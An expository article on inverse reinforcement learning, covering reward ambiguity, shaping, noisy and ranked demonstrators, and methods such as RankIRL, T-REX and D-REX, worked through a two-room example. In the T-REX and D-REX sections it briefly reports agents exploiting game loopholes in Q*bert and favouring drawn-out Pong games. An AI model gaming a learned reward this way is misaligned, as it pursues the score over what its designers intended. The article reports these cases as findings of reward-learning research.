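# Learning rewards from experts who differ in skill or in aims, and from experts seen in different environments

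## Learning a reward from behaviour, and why one environment leaves it open

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring, from an agent's behaviour, the reward function it is optimising. A reward function assigns a number to each action an agent can take in each situation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes this function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Arora and Doshi's *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes IRL as modelling another agent's preferences from what it does, which removes the need to specify the reward by hand.

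One reason to learn a reward from behaviour is that people are bad at turning their intentions into a formula. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* that people would rather show what they think is the right behaviour. The other reason is that a reward should still be useful in a new setting. An algorithm that merely copies an expert's choices (behavioural cloning) produces behaviour for the setting in which the expert worked, whereas a learned reward can be used to train a new agent in a different one. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, count this as the advantage of inverse reinforcement learning over copying. Economists also need to know people's preferences to predict what they would do under new conditions. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability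 and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that predicting how investors would react to a Tobin tax (a tax on financial transactions) requires knowing their preferences as well as how they trade today.

The same behaviour fits many rewards, and agents trained on two of them may act quite differently once the setting changes. Demonstrations also seldom come from a single flawless expert. In an example from Poiani and colleagues, a racing team can draw on professionals, test drivers and trainees. Another team might have one driver on several circuits. Only some of this variety helps to find the reward, and which part of the reward it helps with depends on what varies.

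### The decision problem

A Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. It has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities T(s'|s,a) that give the chance of moving to state s' after taking action a in state s, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward function r(s,a). "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The *environment* consists of the states, actions and transition probabilities, but not the reward. Almost everything below depends on this distinction between environment and reward.

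A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. The return of an agent that follows a policy is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by γ once for every step of delay, or r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The value V(s) is the average return from state s onwards, and Q(s,a) is the average return if the agent takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. For an optimal policy, the *advantage gap* ζ(s,a) = V(s) − Q(s,a) is the discounted future reward an agent gives up by taking a once and acting optimally from then on. It is zero for the best action and never negative.

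In a simple example, an agent moves between two rooms, L and R. It earns 1 for each step it spends in R and 0 for each step in L. Button 1 keeps it where it is, button 2 moves it to the other room, and γ is 0.5. The agent should press 2 in L and 1 in R. Once in R, it stays there and earns 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, so V(R) = 2. From L, it earns nothing on the first step and then moves to R, so V(L) = 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. Pressing the wrong button once lowers the return by 0.5 in either room. Staying in L gives 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 instead of 1, and leaving R gives 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 instead of 2.

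| Room | Button | Leads to | Reward r | Q | Gap ζ | Reward r' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1 | L | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| L | 2 | R | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| R | 1 | R | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| R | 2 | L | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The last column holds a second reward function, r', which gives 0 for the correct button and −0.5 for the wrong one. An agent that maximises r' presses 2 in L and 1 in R, like an agent that maximises r.

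### All the rewards that fit

Suppose an observer knows how the buttons work, knows γ, and sees an expert always press 2 in L and 1 in R. The observer cannot tell r from r'. It also cannot rule out the reward that is zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal under it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called this degeneracy and treated it as a key issue for every version of the problem they studied. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, say Russell had already noticed it in 1998, and stress that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward.

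One response is to stop looking for a single answer and describe all of them. The *feasible reward set* contains every reward function under which the observed behaviour satisfies the assumed model of the expert. For an expert who always acts optimally, that means every reward that makes the expert's policy optimal. The idea is implicit in Ng and Russell's work, and *Reward Compatibility* (2025) credits Metelli and colleagues with the first analysis of how many samples it takes to estimate the set. They also gave it an explicit form. A reward is feasible if and only if one can write it as

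r = −ζ + (E − γP)V

where ζ is any table of non-negative numbers that is zero wherever the expert does take the action, and V is any function of the state whatsoever. E and P are bookkeeping. E copies V(s) to every action in state s, and P averages V over the states the action may lead to. Entry by entry, the formula reads

r(s,a) = −ζ(s,a) + V(s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) V(s'), with the sum over next states s'.

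By definition, Q(s,a) is the immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next state, so r = Q − γPV. An action's Q is also the value of the state minus the action's gap ζ, so Q = EV − ζ. Substituting the second equation into the first gives the formula r = (E − γP)V − ζ.

The numbers ζ are the advantage gaps of actions the expert never takes. An observer who sees the expert press button 2 in L learns only that button 1 is no better there. Button 1 might be slightly worse or ruinous, because any non-negative gap is consistent with the expert never pressing it. The ζ piece depends on the expert's policy and not on the environment.

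The other piece, (E − γP)V, is the *shaping term*. It depends on the environment and not on the expert. Rolland and colleagues explain it as inflating the reward in the current period and lowering it in the next. The agent receives V(s) for being in s and loses γV(s') for the state it moves to. On the next step it receives V(s'), which is discounted to γV(s') and cancels the loss. Over the whole stream of rewards, only the V of the starting state remains. Every policy's return from that state therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of policies does not change.

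In the two-room example, the formula gives the true reward when the gaps for the wrong buttons are 0.5, V(L) = 1 and V(R) = 2. For instance, the entry for button 2 in R is −0.5 + 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 1, which matches the true reward. With the same gaps but V set to zero in both rooms, the formula gives r'. If V stays at zero, gaps of zero give the reward that is zero everywhere, and gaps of 100 give a reward of −100 for the wrong buttons. All four rewards are feasible.

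The reward table has four entries, and the formula has four free numbers (two gaps and two values). Each choice of these numbers gives a different table. The expert's behaviour requires only that the two gaps are not negative, so it does not fix any entry in the table or any equation between entries. Likewise, in any finite problem where the expert always takes the same action in a given state, the formula has as many free numbers as the table has entries, and the behaviour constrains only the signs of the gaps.

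More recordings would not show which reward in the feasible set above is the expert's. Metelli and colleagues identify two errors that shrink with more data, one from misjudging which actions the expert takes and one from misestimating the transition probabilities. Even with neither error, every reward in the feasible set would still fit the expert's behaviour.

One of the freedoms, adding the same constant to every reward, is harmless but cannot be removed by observing the expert in any number of environments. It arises when V is the same number c in every state, which makes the shaping term c − γc everywhere, whatever the transition probabilities are. At best, then, the reward is *identifiable up to a constant*, meaning that this is the only freedom left. If the expert always takes the best action, even this is impossible, because doubling every reward changes no optimal policy in any environment,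 so the scale of the reward is also undetermined.

### When the buttons change

This ambiguity matters little if the agent will work in the environment where the observer watched the expert. Metelli and colleagues note that when the gaps on all untaken actions are strictly positive, the expert's policy is the only optimal one. So r' is a good training signal in the original two rooms.

If the effects of the buttons are swapped, so that button 1 moves the agent and button 2 keeps it where it is, an agent trained on the true reward r learns to press 1 in L and 2 in R. An agent trained on r' still presses 2 in L and 1 in R. If it starts in L it stays there, and if it starts in R it moves to L and then stays. This is optimal under r', which gives 0 for both presses and never gives more than 0. Under the true reward, the agent earns 0 starting from L, where 1 was possible, and 1 starting from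 R, where 2 was possible.

In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a learned reward transfers to new transition probabilities if its optimal policy under them agrees with that of the true reward. By this standard, r' does not transfer.

The failure of r' when the dynamics change may seem to contradict a well-known theorem, since r' differs from r only by a shaping term. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) showed that adding a shaping term preserves the optimal policy, and that no other addition is guaranteed to do so without further assumptions about the decision process. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) restates the result as holding under arbitrary transition dynamics.

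The theorem is about rewards for transitions, which may depend on where the agent lands. As a transition reward, r' gives 0 for landing in R and −0.5 for landing in L, and an agent trained on it still goes to R after the exchange. The r' in the table assigns the same numbers to the buttons instead. The two versions agree on every step the agent can take in the original environment, because each button always leads to the same place there. Writing shaping as a table of states and actions averages it over the original transition probabilities, so the table still depends on those probabilities in an environment where they no longer hold.

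Metelli and colleagues note that a reward that explains the expert's behaviour in the source environment is not guaranteed to make the expert's policy optimal in the target environment. They therefore assume that every reward feasible in the source environment is also feasible in the target. They consider this assumption unavoidable in their setting, where the observer sees optimal behaviour in only one environment. The two-room example violates it, because r' is feasible before the exchange but not after.

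Ng and Russell suggested choosing, from the feasible rewards, the one that maximally separates the expert's policy from other policies. This rule makes things worse when the reward is a table with one entry per room and button, each between −1 and 1. The sum of the two gaps is largest with 1 for button 1 in R and −1 for the wrong button in each room. The entry for button 2 in L drops out of the sum, so it can be set to 0. After the exchange, an agent trained on this reward sits in L, just as with r'. This happens because a rule that favours a large margin for the expert's buttons puts reward on the buttons, which are what the exchange changed.

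Restricting the form of the reward does better here. If the observer already knows that the reward depends only on the room, both inequalities reduce to R being at least as good as L. Unless the two rooms are equally good, any reward of that form still works after the exchange.

Even a reward that depends only on the state cannot always be learned from one environment. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024) uses a maze where the reward depends only on the square, and three of the squares are goals. The expert walks to the nearest goal, so someone who watches only in that maze, however often, cannot find out where the other two are. If a wall later blocks the way to the nearest goal, the learned reward does not indicate where to go instead. The paper also cites Toyer et al. (2020), who found that IRL methods specialised so heavily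 to the transition dynamics of the demonstrations that even minor changes made them fail.

### Experts who sometimes choose badly

So far the expert has always chosen a best action. Real experts make mistakes, and the usual model makes use of them. A *noisily rational expert* chooses better actions more often, but not always. Rolland and colleagues define such an expert as one who maximises the discounted sum of the reward plus λ times the entropy of the policy. Entropy measures how evenly the expert spreads its choices over the actions. The number λ is the *noise level*. At zero the expert always takes a best action, and as λ grows the choices become closer to uniformly random. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a similar model, the Boltzmann-rational expert, whose probability of choosing an action is proportional to exp(cQ(s,a)), where Q is the optimal Q-function and a larger c means a more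 reliable expert. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described the entropy-based version as the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

Such an expert's mistakes are informative because the expert makes a mistake less often when it loses more reward. In both rooms the wrong button is worth 0.5 less than the right one, and both models give the same odds: the expert presses the right button exp(0.5/λ) times as often as the wrong one. At λ = 0.5 that is about 2.7 times as often, or 73% against 27%. An observer who knows λ can recover the gap of 0.5 by taking the logarithm of the ratio and multiplying by λ. The reward that gives −5 for a wrong button was feasible when the expert never erred, but it is now ruled out, because under it the expert would press the wrong button only about once in 22,000 times.

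The observer has to know λ. An observer who believed λ was 1 would infer gaps of 1 from the same frequencies, because the data determine only the ratio of the gap to the noise.

A theorem of Cao and colleagues, which Rolland and colleagues restate, gives exactly what remains open. Take any policy that gives every action some probability, and choose any function v of the state. Then there is one and only one reward for which that policy is the noisily rational one and v is its value function (with the entropy bonus included):

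r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) v(s').

This formula has the same form as the one for the optimal expert, except that λ log π(a|s), which the observer can measure, replaces the unknown gaps. The shaping term is unchanged, so there is still one free number for every state.

In the two rooms, the four degrees of freedom of the optimal case are reduced to two, v(L) and v(R). Raising both together only adds a constant to the reward, so the one remaining unknown is the difference d = v(R) − v(L), which is how much more it is worth to be in R than in L. For the true reward d is 1, and for r' it is 0. Both rewards produce the same 73% and 27%, so we cannot tell them apart with any amount of noisy data from these two rooms. After the buttons are exchanged, however, d determines where an agent trained to act optimally goes. With gaps of 0.5, it goes to R when d is above 0.5 and to L when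 d is below 0.5.

Metelli and colleagues mention that one can learn how bad the untaken actions are by watching either a stochastic expert of this kind or optimal behaviour in several different environments. In the example, the expert's noise reveals the gaps, but it can't distinguish r from r' because both have the same gaps.

### Three ways in which demonstrations can vary

Everything so far has assumed one expert, one reward and one environment. In relating their work to earlier research, Kleine Buening and colleagues distinguish three other cases: experts of varying quality in a fixed environment, experts who optimise different rewards in a fixed environment, and demonstrations under varying environment dynamics. Research on these cases has developed largely separately, and each case changes the formula in a different way.

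When experts differ in **skill**, they share the same reward r and transition probabilities T but follow different policies. In the two rooms, a beginner might know that R is the better room but press the wrong button a third of the time. The observer then sees actions that the best expert never takes. How much it can learn from them depends on what else it knows. It might have only a ranking of the demonstrators, or a *sub-optimality bound* ξ, which is a known limit on how far an expert's return falls short of the best expert's. Poiani and colleagues assume such a bound.

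When experts differ in their **reward**, T stays the same and there are several functions r to find. For example, a second person might like L and dislike R, and so press 1 in L and 2 in R. If the recordings don't identify the person, the problem is known as *multiple-intention IRL*, and the observer has to sort the demonstrations before it can explain them. Pooling them instead can be badly misleading, because an equal mix of these two people presses each button half the time in each room, as someone with no preference would, even though both care a good deal about where they are.

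When the **environment** differs, r stays the same and T changes. Suppose the observer watches the person who likes R before and after someone swaps the buttons. After the swap, this person presses 1 in L, and r' gives −0.5 for that. The same reward must now satisfy the formula with two different matrices P. Cao and colleagues, and then Rolland and colleagues, showed that for noisily rational experts this can make the reward identifiable up to a constant if the environments differ enough. Rolland and colleagues expressed this requirement as a condition on the rank of a matrix. A difference in the discount factor can sometimes have the same effect, even when the transition probabilities don't change.

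Experts often differ in skill, reward and environment at once. Two racing drivers, for example, may differ in ability, in how much they care about sparing the tyres, and in the car they drive. In a single environment, an expert who never errs leaves open both the sizes of the gaps and the values in the shaping term. A noisily rational expert with a known noise level leaves open only the values. The remaining question, for each unknown, is whether a difference in skill or a difference in reward can settle it, or whether it needs a second environment.

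## Demonstrators ranked from worst to best

A ranking from worst to best is the least an observer can know about how several demonstrators differ in skill. The demonstrators all pursue the same reward in the same environment, and a judge or a score ranks them without measuring how far apart they are. Castro, Li and Zhang (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts*, proposed an early method for this case, RankIRL. Castro wrote the paper as a postdoctoral researcher in 2011, and the machine learning conference NIPS rejected it. He posted it almost unchanged eight years later because Daniel Brown, a student working on similar methods, wanted to cite one of its propositions. Castro warns in the preface that he would not submit the paper for review in this form. He also says he no longer has the code or the data, which the proposition does not depend on.

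### What an expert's behaviour hides

Suppose an agent starts in state s₀ and takes one of three actions, after which the episode ends. Action a leads to s₁ and a reward of 1, b leads to s₂ and a reward of −δ, and c leads to s₃ and a reward of 0, where δ is any positive number. The expert takes a, one poor demonstrator takes b, and another takes c.

An estimated reward of 1 in s₁ and 0 in the other two states still makes a the only optimal choice, so it explains the expert's behaviour perfectly. But under this estimate the two poor demonstrators are equally good. Since δ can be arbitrarily large, an estimate that fits the expert can fail to reflect a difference of any size between two alternatives (Proposition 1).

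In the terms of the previous section, the advantage gap of b is 1 + δ under the true reward and 1 under the estimate, and an expert who never takes b is consistent with both. Restricting the reward to depend only on the state was enough in the two-room example but doesn't help here, because both rewards already depend only on the state. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, reuse the example and consider what happens if action a later leads to s₂. If b and c still lead where they did, all three actions are worth 0 under the estimate, so an agent trained on it has no reason to avoid the two that lose δ under the true reward.

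If the observer also learns that the demonstrator who took c did better than the one who took b, the estimated reward must be higher in s₃ than in s₂. This breaks the tie but does not recover δ, because a reward of −0.001 in s₂ fits the ranking as well as −5 million does.

### Fitting a reward to a ranking

RankIRL assumes that the reward in a state s is a weighted sum of known features, w·φ(s). The return of a policy is then w·μ, where μ is the policy's *feature expectations*, the average discounted total of each feature it collects. The observer can estimate μ from recordings. Each demonstrator belongs to one of k ranks, with k the best. The aim is to find a single w that gives every demonstrator a higher return than anyone in a lower rank.

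Castro and colleagues treat this as ordinal regression, the statistical problem of predicting ordered categories. For each boundary between a rank r and the next one up, they place two thresholds, a_r and b_r, on the scale of estimated returns. They then minimise

Σ (a_r − b_r) + C Σ (ε_i + ς_i)

under these constraints:

| Constraint | What it does |
|---|---|
| w·μ_i ≤ a_r + ε_i for each i in rank r | Keeps rank r below the lower threshold |
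| w·μ_i ≥ b_r − ς_i for each i in rank r+1 | Keeps the next rank above the upper threshold |
| a_r ≤ b_r | Prevents a negative margin between the two ranks |
| b_r ≤ a_(r+1) | Keeps the ranks in order along the scale |
| ‖w‖ ≤ 1 | Prevents wider margins from merely multiplying w |
| ε_i ≥ 0, ς_i ≥ 0 | Lets a demonstrator cross a threshold at a cost, with no credit for staying clear of it |

The margin between two neighbouring ranks is b_r − a_r, so minimising the first sum maximises the total margin. The second sum penalises the slack variables ε and ς, with a coefficient C that Castro and colleagues set to 1 throughout. Positive slack marks a demonstrator whom the weights put in the wrong place or too close to another rank, so it also helps to find errors in the ranking. They suggest removing or swapping the demonstrators with the largest slack.

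The method searches for the weights without solving a decision problem. The standard algorithm at the time, from Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship learning via inverse reinforcement learning* (2004), solves one in every round. Each round, it finds weights under which the expert scores higher than every policy computed so far, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds that policy to the list.

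Castro and colleagues also count it as an advantage that their program always gives the same weights for the same data, but it does so because its rule favors wide margins. Other weights reproduce the same ranking with narrower margins, and the demonstrations don't rule them out.

### A grid and the taxis of Hangzhou

The first test was a room of 16 by 16 cells in which even rows are clearly better than odd ones, although the optimal policy does not show it. There was one feature per cell, so the weights were the reward. The top rank held the optimal policy. The second moved right along even rows, the third right along odd rows, and the fourth left along odd rows. RankIRL learned to prefer even rows. Relative to the true optimum, its policies consistently did at least 20% better than those of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, whose results also varied considerably with its random starting policy.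 This is a fair illustration of the proposition, but the lower ranks differed in exactly the respect that the expert's behaviour did not show, and real demonstrators might not differ in that way.

The other test used a year of GPS records from 5,000 taxi drivers in Hangzhou to learn where a driver should go to find the next passenger. Castro and colleagues ranked drivers by the share of the day they spent without a passenger, and used one month of weekday data from ten taxis at each of three ranks. Each state was a road segment with a direction of travel. That made 4,406 weights, too many for their computers, so they split the city into areas, computed the weights for each area separately and then combined them.

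The learned values were high around places such as bus stations and hospitals, and low on mountain roads, where few people wait for taxis. The airport came out as important even though the best drivers did not spend much time there. Downtown was relatively low, which fits an earlier finding that the most successful drivers don't always go where demand is highest, because the traffic there is bad. These results are plausible, but Castro and colleagues report no numerical test of whether a driver who followed the values would find passengers sooner. They also pooled all hours of the day, which they name as a weakness. Because a ranking does not fix the scale of a reward, and each area had its own limit on the size of w, some of the contrast between distant parts of the map may come from the scaling.

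### Beating the best demonstrator

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, replaced hand-chosen features with a neural network. Their method is called Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX). The network assigns a reward to each state in a recording, and R_i is the sum of these rewards over recording i. If recording j ranks above recording i, training increases

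P(j better than i) = exp(R_j) / (exp(R_i) + exp(R_j)).

Sums of 3 and 2, for example, give a probability of 73%. The training loss is the sum of −log P over all ranked pairs. To get thousands of pairs from a dozen recordings, T-REX cuts out random snippets and labels each pair of snippets by the ranks of the recordings they come from. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a new agent on the learned reward.

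The two-room example shows how such an agent can do better than anyone it learned from. Suppose one demonstrator starts in L and stays there, while another moves back and forth by always pressing 2. Their true returns are 0 and 0.67. If the reward depends only on the room, the second can be better than the first only if R is worth more than L. An agent trained on any such reward goes to R and stays there, which neither demonstrator did, and earns 1. This result depends on restricting the reward to rooms, because a reward for pressing button 2 would explain the same ranking but make moving back and forth optimal.

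In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning*, Brown and colleagues prove a condition under which this is guaranteed to work. Suppose the learned reward is w·φ(s), with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1, and is wrong by at most e in any state. The new agent beats the demonstrations on average if their shortfall from the optimal return exceeds

Δ + 2e/(1 − γ),

where Δ is the largest difference between the agent's feature expectations and those of the optimal policy. The expression is an upper limit on the new agent's own shortfall. Collecting different features costs at most Δ, and the error in the reward can mislead by up to e per step for each of the two policies. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 per state already costs up to 2. The guarantee is therefore easiest to meet when the demonstrators are poor, and checking it requires a number that the ranking doesn't supply.

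The main experiments used snapshots of a reinforcement learning agent during its training as demonstrators, and ranked their demonstrations by true score. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games. In Breakout it scored 221 against the best demonstration's 32, but in Hero it scored 0 against 13,235. These figures are the best of three training runs, so they overstate the method's typical performance. When Brown and colleagues paid online workers to rank the recordings instead, the labels agreed with the true order on 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five games.

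A method can score highly without having found the true reward. In Q\*bert, T-REX scored 32,346, compared with 800 for the best demonstration, yet the learned reward predicted true scores poorly. The agent had found a repeatable way to make an enemy jump off the edge, which no demonstrator had shown. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games without a clear win or loss.

### Rankings made by adding noise

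If nobody has ranked the recordings, an observer can make worse ones by adding noise and rank those. Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation (D-REX), the method in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning*, first trains a copy of the demonstrator by behavioural cloning. It then makes the copy choose a random action with probability ε, records it at several values of ε, and ranks recordings with a higher ε as worse. The remaining steps are the same as in T-REX.

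This relies on performance getting worse as the noise ε increases. Brown and colleagues support this assumption with a simplified calculation in which the copy picks the best of |A| actions with the same probability β in every state. Its chance of a wrong action is (1 − β)(1 − ε) + ε(|A| − 1)/|A|, which rises with ε whenever the copy does better than random choice (β > 1/|A|). The calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious and doesn't account for one mistake leading to others.

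In tests on seven Atari games and two simulated robots, D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. The exception was Pong, where D-REX scored −9.5 and the best demonstration scored 14. In Q\*bert, the agent exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. Excluding Q\*bert, D-REX improved on the best demonstration by an average of 39% in the Atari games.

Brown and colleagues use Proposition 1 to argue for rankings, but adding noise to a copied expert cannot produce the ranking that the proposition requires. If the copied expert always takes a, random actions produce b and c equally often at every noise level. The resulting ranking puts a ahead of both but does not distinguish b from c, however large δ is. A real demonstrator who took c and did better than one who took b would add information about the reward, while the noise adds only the observer's assumption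 that the expert's choices are better than random ones.

*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), which presents a competing method that infers skill from unlabelled data, questions that assumption, noting that performance may not fall steadily with noise in more complex domains. It also notes that both T-REX and D-REX fix the reward before training the agent, which may then reach states that no demonstration covered. Penson's *Analysis Of T-REX Inverse Reinforcement Learning When Provided Natural Data*, a small student project, offers a little evidence on how T-REX performs on harder tasks. With ten demonstrations, the average return was 0.95 in an empty grid but 0.36 when the agent had to fetch a key and open a door.

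### What a complete ranking leaves open

Even a perfect judge who ranked every possible policy in one environment would leave part of the reward undetermined. When a shaping term built from a function V of the state is part of the reward, the values of V at intermediate states cancel, as the previous section explained. Over the first n steps, the term therefore changes the average return of a policy only by

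V(s₀) − γⁿV(s_n),

with V averaged over the states the policy reaches. As n grows, the last term vanishes and only V(s₀) remains. If the start is random, the change is the average of V over the starting states. Either way it is the same for every policy, so the differences between their returns stay exactly as they were. Multiplying the reward by a positive number changes the differences but not their order. A complete ranking therefore leaves both the shaping term and the scale open.

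In the two rooms, with every demonstrator starting in L, the returns are:

| Behaviour | Return under r | Return under r' |
|---|---|---|
| Press 2 in L and 1 in R | 1 | 0 |
| Press 2 in both rooms | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| Press 1 in L | 0 | −1 |

Each return is exactly 1 lower under r' than under r, so even a judge who reported the numerical differences between returns could not help an observer tell r from r'.

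The ranking does give some information about the gaps. Pressing 1 in L forever loses 2 times the gap in L, and always pressing 2 loses 0.67 times the gap in R. If the second behaviour ranks higher, the gap in L must be more than a third of the gap in R. Ranking policies that choose at random between the buttons narrows the possible ratios further, and a complete ranking of all of them gives the exact ratio of the two gaps. Frequencies from a noisily rational expert with a known noise level give the size of both gaps, so one such expert provides more information about the gaps than a complete ranking.

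Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which changes to a reward leave each kind of data unchanged, and their results agree with this. Preferences between lotteries over complete trajectories determine the reward up to positive scaling, the rewards of unreachable steps, and shaping by a V that is equal in all possible starting states. V must be equal there because a lottery can favour one starting state over another. In the two rooms, the best run from L earns 1 and the best run from R earns 2 under r, while both earn 0 under r', so comparing these runs would separate the two rewards. Policies that share the same random start cannot be compared in this way. Skalse and colleagues leave the exact ambiguity of a full ranking of policies to future work.

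Brown and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion in the D-REX paper. They measure ambiguity as the volume of the set of weights that remain possible, and show that knowing a total ranking never leaves a larger volume than knowing only the optimal policy. Under simplifying assumptions, each random comparison also halves the set of wrong weights, so seven would remove 99% of it. The calculation covers only weights that some comparison in the environment can rule out. Volume can also be misleading. In the two rooms, a complete ranking fixes one ratio among four numbers, which reduces the volume to zero, but r and r' both remain in the set.

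Rewards that depend only on the state allow less shaping, but Skalse and colleagues note that some usually remains. In the decision problem of Proposition 1, adding the same number to the rewards of s₁, s₂ and s₃ doesn't change how the demonstrators compare, because each demonstrator enters exactly one of those states. But if a new environment allows the agent to stay in s₀ with zero reward, whether it should leave depends on that number.

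### Comparing pieces of behaviour

A judge who compares short segments can detect shaping, because the term γⁿV(s_n) has not yet vanished. For segments of equal length, shaping changes the returns by the same amount if the first and last states match, but generally by different amounts if either differs. In room L, a single press of either button earns 0 under r, so a judge who counts only the reward within the segment calls it a tie. Under r', button 2 earns 0 and button 1 earns −0.5, so the judge prefers button 2. With gaps of 0.5, the difference between the two presses is 0.5 − 0.5d, where d = v(R) − v(L), which the noisy expert's behaviour did not determine.

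Skalse and colleagues show how much can be learned from such comparisons in the best case. Suppose the judge makes Boltzmann-distributed errors of a known size and compares every possible pair of segments many times, including pairs with the empty segment, which earns nothing. The odds of preferring a single step to the empty segment then determine the reward for that step exactly, including its scale and any added constant. Less can be learned from a judge who never errs, because the comparisons give only the order of the segments. That order still determines the reward up to scale in some decision problems, but in others it is consistent with any transformation that preserves the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero.

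T-REX trains on snippets with different first and last states, but this does not give it the same information. Nobody judges the snippets directly, and their labels come from the ranking of whole recordings. In most of the Atari games, Brown and colleagues also required that the snippet from the better recording start no earlier than the one from the worse recording. They note that this encourages rewards that increase as the game progresses. Using this sampling rule therefore amounts to choosing a shaping term.

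The result for segments also depends on how the judge understands the question, since someone asked which of two clips is better may give credit for where a clip ends. If the judge adds the best return still available from the last state, shaping raises that return by γⁿV(s_n), which cancels the term that made the segments informative. In room L, this judge prefers button 2 by 0.5 under both r and r'.

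## Experts whose shortfall from the best is known

A ranking gives the order of the demonstrators but not how far apart they are. *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024; first version January 2024) analyzes what an observer gains from knowing something about these distances. It assumes that one expert acts optimally and several others do not. For each weaker expert i, the observer knows a sub-optimality bound ξᵢ, an upper limit on how far that expert's return falls short of the best expert's from any shared starting state. The bound may be a crude overestimate, and the observer needs no theory of why the weaker expert makes mistakes.

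### One inequality per expert and starting state

A reward is feasible if it makes the best expert's policy optimal and keeps every weaker expert's shortfall within its bound. Poiani and colleagues consider only rewards between 0 and 1, so no return can exceed 1/(1 − γ), and a bound of that size or larger has no effect.

The first requirement gives the two-part form r = −ζ + (E − γP)V from the first section. Their theorem turns the second requirement into inequalities on the advantage gaps ζ. For each weaker expert i and each starting state,

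Σ_s d(s) Σ_a πᵢ(a|s) ζ(s,a) ≤ ξᵢ.

The inner sum runs over the actions that the best expert never takes in s, and d(s) is expert i's discounted number of visits to s. A reward between 0 and 1 is feasible if and only if it can be written in the two-part form with gaps that satisfy all these inequalities.

The left-hand side is the weaker expert's shortfall. Each time the expert takes an action with gap ζ(s,a), it loses that much future reward, and the discounted losses add up to the difference between the two returns. V cancels because shaping shifts both experts' returns by the same amount.

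In the two rooms, let ζ_L be the gap of button 1 in L and ζ_R the gap of button 2 in R. Both are 0.5 under the true reward. A weaker expert who always presses button 1 chooses the best action in R. In L, this expert stays there and loses ζ_L on every step, for a total of (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …)ζ_L = 2ζ_L. The expert's true shortfall starting from L is 1, because it earns 0 and the best expert earns 1. So with ξ = 1, the theorem gives ζ_L ≤ 0.5.

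Without the weaker expert, the general limit on any gap is 1/(1 − γ) = 2. But in these rooms, rewards between 0 and 1 can't produce a ζ_L above 1, so that expert halves the range of possible values.

The weaker expert does not constrain ζ_R, because it never presses button 2. An action enters the inequality only if the weaker expert takes it and the best expert never does, since any action the best expert takes already has a gap of zero. The table gives the shortfalls of three weaker experts.

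| Weaker expert | Shortfall from L | Shortfall from R | True values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses 1 | 2ζ_L | 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Always presses 2 | 0.67ζ_R | 1.33ζ_R | 0.33 and 0.67 |
| Presses 1 in L and 2 in R | 2ζ_L | ζ_R + ζ_L | 1 and 1 |

The most useful weaker expert behaves very differently from the best expert and still does almost as well. Suppose a test driver takes an unusual line through a corner and loses a tenth of a second. The team learns that this line is only slightly slower. If a trainee takes another line and crashes, any upper limit on the trainee's shortfall has to be so large that it hardly constrains the reward.

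Observing a weaker expert may shrink the feasible set only modestly, even if that expert is good. In one of Poiani and colleagues' examples, two actions lead to the same place. The best expert takes the first, so its reward must be at least as large as the second's, which leaves half of the square of possible reward pairs. A weaker expert takes the second. If its shortfall is known to be at most ξ = 0.5, the two rewards can differ by at most 0.5, which removes a quarter of the remaining half.

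### Knowing the shortfall exactly

An observer might instead know that an expert is *at least* ξ worse than the best. Poiani and colleagues show that the theorem still holds with the inequality reversed. Very bad experts are then the most useful, because a large minimum shortfall forces some of the gaps to be large.

Knowing the exact shortfall helps even more. Suppose a weaker expert always takes the same action in a given state, that action is never the best expert's, and the expert falls short by exactly ξ from every starting state. Then each of its actions has a gap of exactly ξ(1 − γ). The last expert in the table meets these conditions with a shortfall of 1 from either room, so both gaps are 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, which is correct.

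The condition on starting states is demanding, because an expert who agrees with the best in even one state can't fall short by the same positive amount from every state. For such an expert, the theorem gives an empty set. The expert who always presses 1, for example, falls short by 1 from L and 0 from R. The same algebra works if the observer knows a separate shortfall for each state. For this expert, it gives ζ_L = 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

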